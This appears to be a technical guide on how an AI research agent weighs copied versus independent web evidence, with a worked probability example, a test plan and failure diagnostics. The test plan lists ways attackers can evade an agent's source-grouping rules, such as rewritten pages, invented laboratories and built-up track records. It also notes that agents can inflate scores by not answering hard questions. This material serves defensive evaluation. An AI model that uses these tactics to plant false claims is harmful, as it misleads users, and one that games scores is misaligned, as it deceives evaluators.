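Suppose an agent starts with a probability of 20% that a wristband's battery lasts nine days. Ten pages say that it does. Five report one magazine's test, and the other five report another magazine's test. A third reviewer ran a separate test and found that the battery does not last nine days. Each independent report has a likelihood ratio of 3, so the contrary one divides the odds by 3.

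The starting odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. If the agent counts all ten pages, the odds become 0.25 × 3¹⁰ ÷ 3 = 4,921, a probability of 0.9998, and it would tell the reader that the claim is almost certain. If it counts only the two origins, the odds become 0.25 × 3² ÷ 3 = 0.75, a probability of 0.43, and it would say that the claim is slightly more likely false than true.

| How the ten pages are related | Worth in independent reports | Probability of the claim |
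|---|---|---|
| One origin, all copies | 1 | 0.20 |
| Two origins, all copies | 2 | 0.43 |
| Two origins, dependence 0.5 | 2.71 | 0.62 |
| Two origins, dependence 0.2 | 3.90 | 0.86 |
| Three origins, all copies | 3 | 0.69 |
| Four origins, all copies | 4 | 0.87 |
| All independent | 10 | 0.9998 |

One grouping mistake can reverse the conclusion. If the agent wrongly treats one copied page as a third test, the probability rises from 0.43 to 0.69. If it wrongly counts the two magazines' tests as one, the probability falls to 0.20, the same as if nobody had tested the battery. Failing to find the contrary test also gives 0.69, so missing one search result can distort the estimate as much as counting a copy as a separate test.

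The rows with a dependence of 0.5 and 0.2 use the yes-or-no calculation from the puzzles. The formula for the effective number of reports would give 0.76 and 0.97, which are much too high. These rows apply only if pages often misreport the test they describe, so that having several pages helps establish what it found. If the pages copied the magazines' results accurately, the answer is 0.43 however many pages there are.

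A source's reliability also affects how much weight it should get. If one of the two tests was the maker's own, its likelihood ratio might be 1.2 instead of 3, because the maker would probably publish a good result whether or not the claim was true. The probability would then be 0.23.

An agent is often unsure about a page. Suppose one of the ten credits nobody, and after comparing its text with the others the agent thinks there is a 30% chance that it reports a third test. The overall probability is 0.7 × 0.43 + 0.3 × 0.69, or about 0.51. Reporting only that number would hide why the agent is unsure. It could write:

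"Ten pages say the battery lasts nine days, but nine of them repeat two magazines' tests. A third reviewer tested it and disagreed. I think the claim is about as likely to be false as true. The tenth page gives no source, and if it describes a separate test, the claim is more likely true than not."

### A test plan

A developer can test the procedure with sets of questions that differ only in where the evidence came from. Wang and colleagues did this with invented claims, keeping the wording and the number of entries the same while changing how many studies stood behind them. Their main conditions adapt easily to web pages:

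| Pages supporting the claim | Pages against it | What a good agent concludes |
|---|---|---|
| One | One | Undecided |
| Five from one origin | One | Undecided |
| Five from five origins | One | Probably true |
| One | Five from one origin | Undecided |
| One | Five from five origins | Probably false |

The reversed conditions can expose an agent that tends to answer yes, or no, whatever the evidence. The conditions with five origins matter as much as those with one, because a method can stop an agent from over-counting by making it ignore evidence. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with rewards for right answers, correct counts and new sources, and penalties for revisiting sources. Its accuracy on the invented claims rose by 41.5 points. But when six sources were available, it reached only about a third of them, compared with more than four-fifths before training, and its accuracy on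 real scientific claims fell. An agent using a simple program that grouped equivalent entries came within about four points of the trained model's accuracy on the invented claims and reached more of the sources.

The test also needs legitimate specialist clusters, such as sets of real papers from small fields. An agent should give them credit for each separate dataset. Krishna and colleagues' medical cases suggest two more controls. The first adds a positive result about the wrong group of patients, which should not change the agent's confidence in the claim. The second adds an applicable result that contradicts the claim, which should lower the agent's confidence.

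The attackers in the test should know the agent's rules and adapt to them:

- If the agent keeps the earliest report, they publish first.
- If it compares wording, they have a model rewrite each page.
- If it counts stated origins, they credit each page to a different invented laboratory.
- If it merges similar pages, they copy phrases from a rival's honest test so that the agent treats the rival as part of their group.
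- If it rewards a good record, they publish accurate claims for months before the false one.

The planted pages from the HAE-GEO benchmark could serve as a starting point, since they already come with three levels of support.

Evaluators should report three separate scores: the share of false claims the agent accepts, the share of true claims it fails to accept, and the searches, tokens and time it uses. A single accuracy figure depends too much on the mix of true and false claims. In a test where 90% of the claims are false, an agent that rejects everything is 90% accurate but useless, because it never accepts a true claim. Refusals and badly formatted answers should count as failures to accept a true claim. Otherwise an agent could improve its score by failing to answer the hard questions.

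Running each question three ways helps to locate a problem. The agent works first without groups, then with groups it finds itself, and finally with the correct groups supplied. If it does well only with the correct groups, the fault is in the grouping. If it does badly even then, the fault is in a later step. Many published experiments cover only the last version. Metales and colleagues state that their tests of how models judge copies don't show that a model can identify independent reporting, because the tests supplied the information about origins.

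The test can also count the same evidence many times. An early experiment in *RAGWarrant* (2026) appeared to show an extremely precise advantage for one system, based on 49,850 paired results. These came from running 4,985 questions ten times each, and the researchers later found that every pair contained the same single difference. They then reclassified the result as inconclusive.

Developers should group questions that share sources when they calculate the margin of error. *MisleadQA* (2026) has 959 questions but treats them as 489 groups for this purpose. When the researchers also merged groups that shared documents, 132 remained.

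### Signs that a step has failed

Some failures are visible in the agent's records before anyone knows whether its answer was right.

| Step | Sign of trouble | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | A cited page does not contain the claim | A random sample of citations, by hand |
| Grouping | The number of origins rises whenever the number of pages does | Pages that credit nobody, and credits to unknown sources |
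| Dependence | Adding an exact copy changes the probability | Whether the program removed the copy before combining |
| Reliability | Claims rated at 80% turn out true far more or less often than that | The track record of each type of source |
| Combining | Accepted claims are more often false when the agent read more pages | Whether the program adds votes and ignores relevant silence |
| Writing | The text is more confident than the program's result | Whether the model saw the result and the contrary evidence |

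A developer can check the grouping and dependence steps without labeled questions. Adding five exact copies of a page the agent already has should not change the answer, but adding a separate test by a source of ordinary reliability should. If neither addition has an effect, the agent is probably ignoring new evidence. The sign for combining is Wu's prediction, which nobody had tested when the paper appeared. Interpreting it takes some care, because questions with many pages may also be harder or more often about false claims.

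Contrary evidence can get lost between steps, especially when several agents share the work. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026) describes how to find where a fact was lost by checking for it in four places: the pages the agents read, the reports the worker agents sent, the evidence that reached the lead agent, and the final answer. In the battery example, the third reviewer's test might appear in the pages but not in any worker's report. More searching would not fix that, because a worker had already found the test and left it out of its report.
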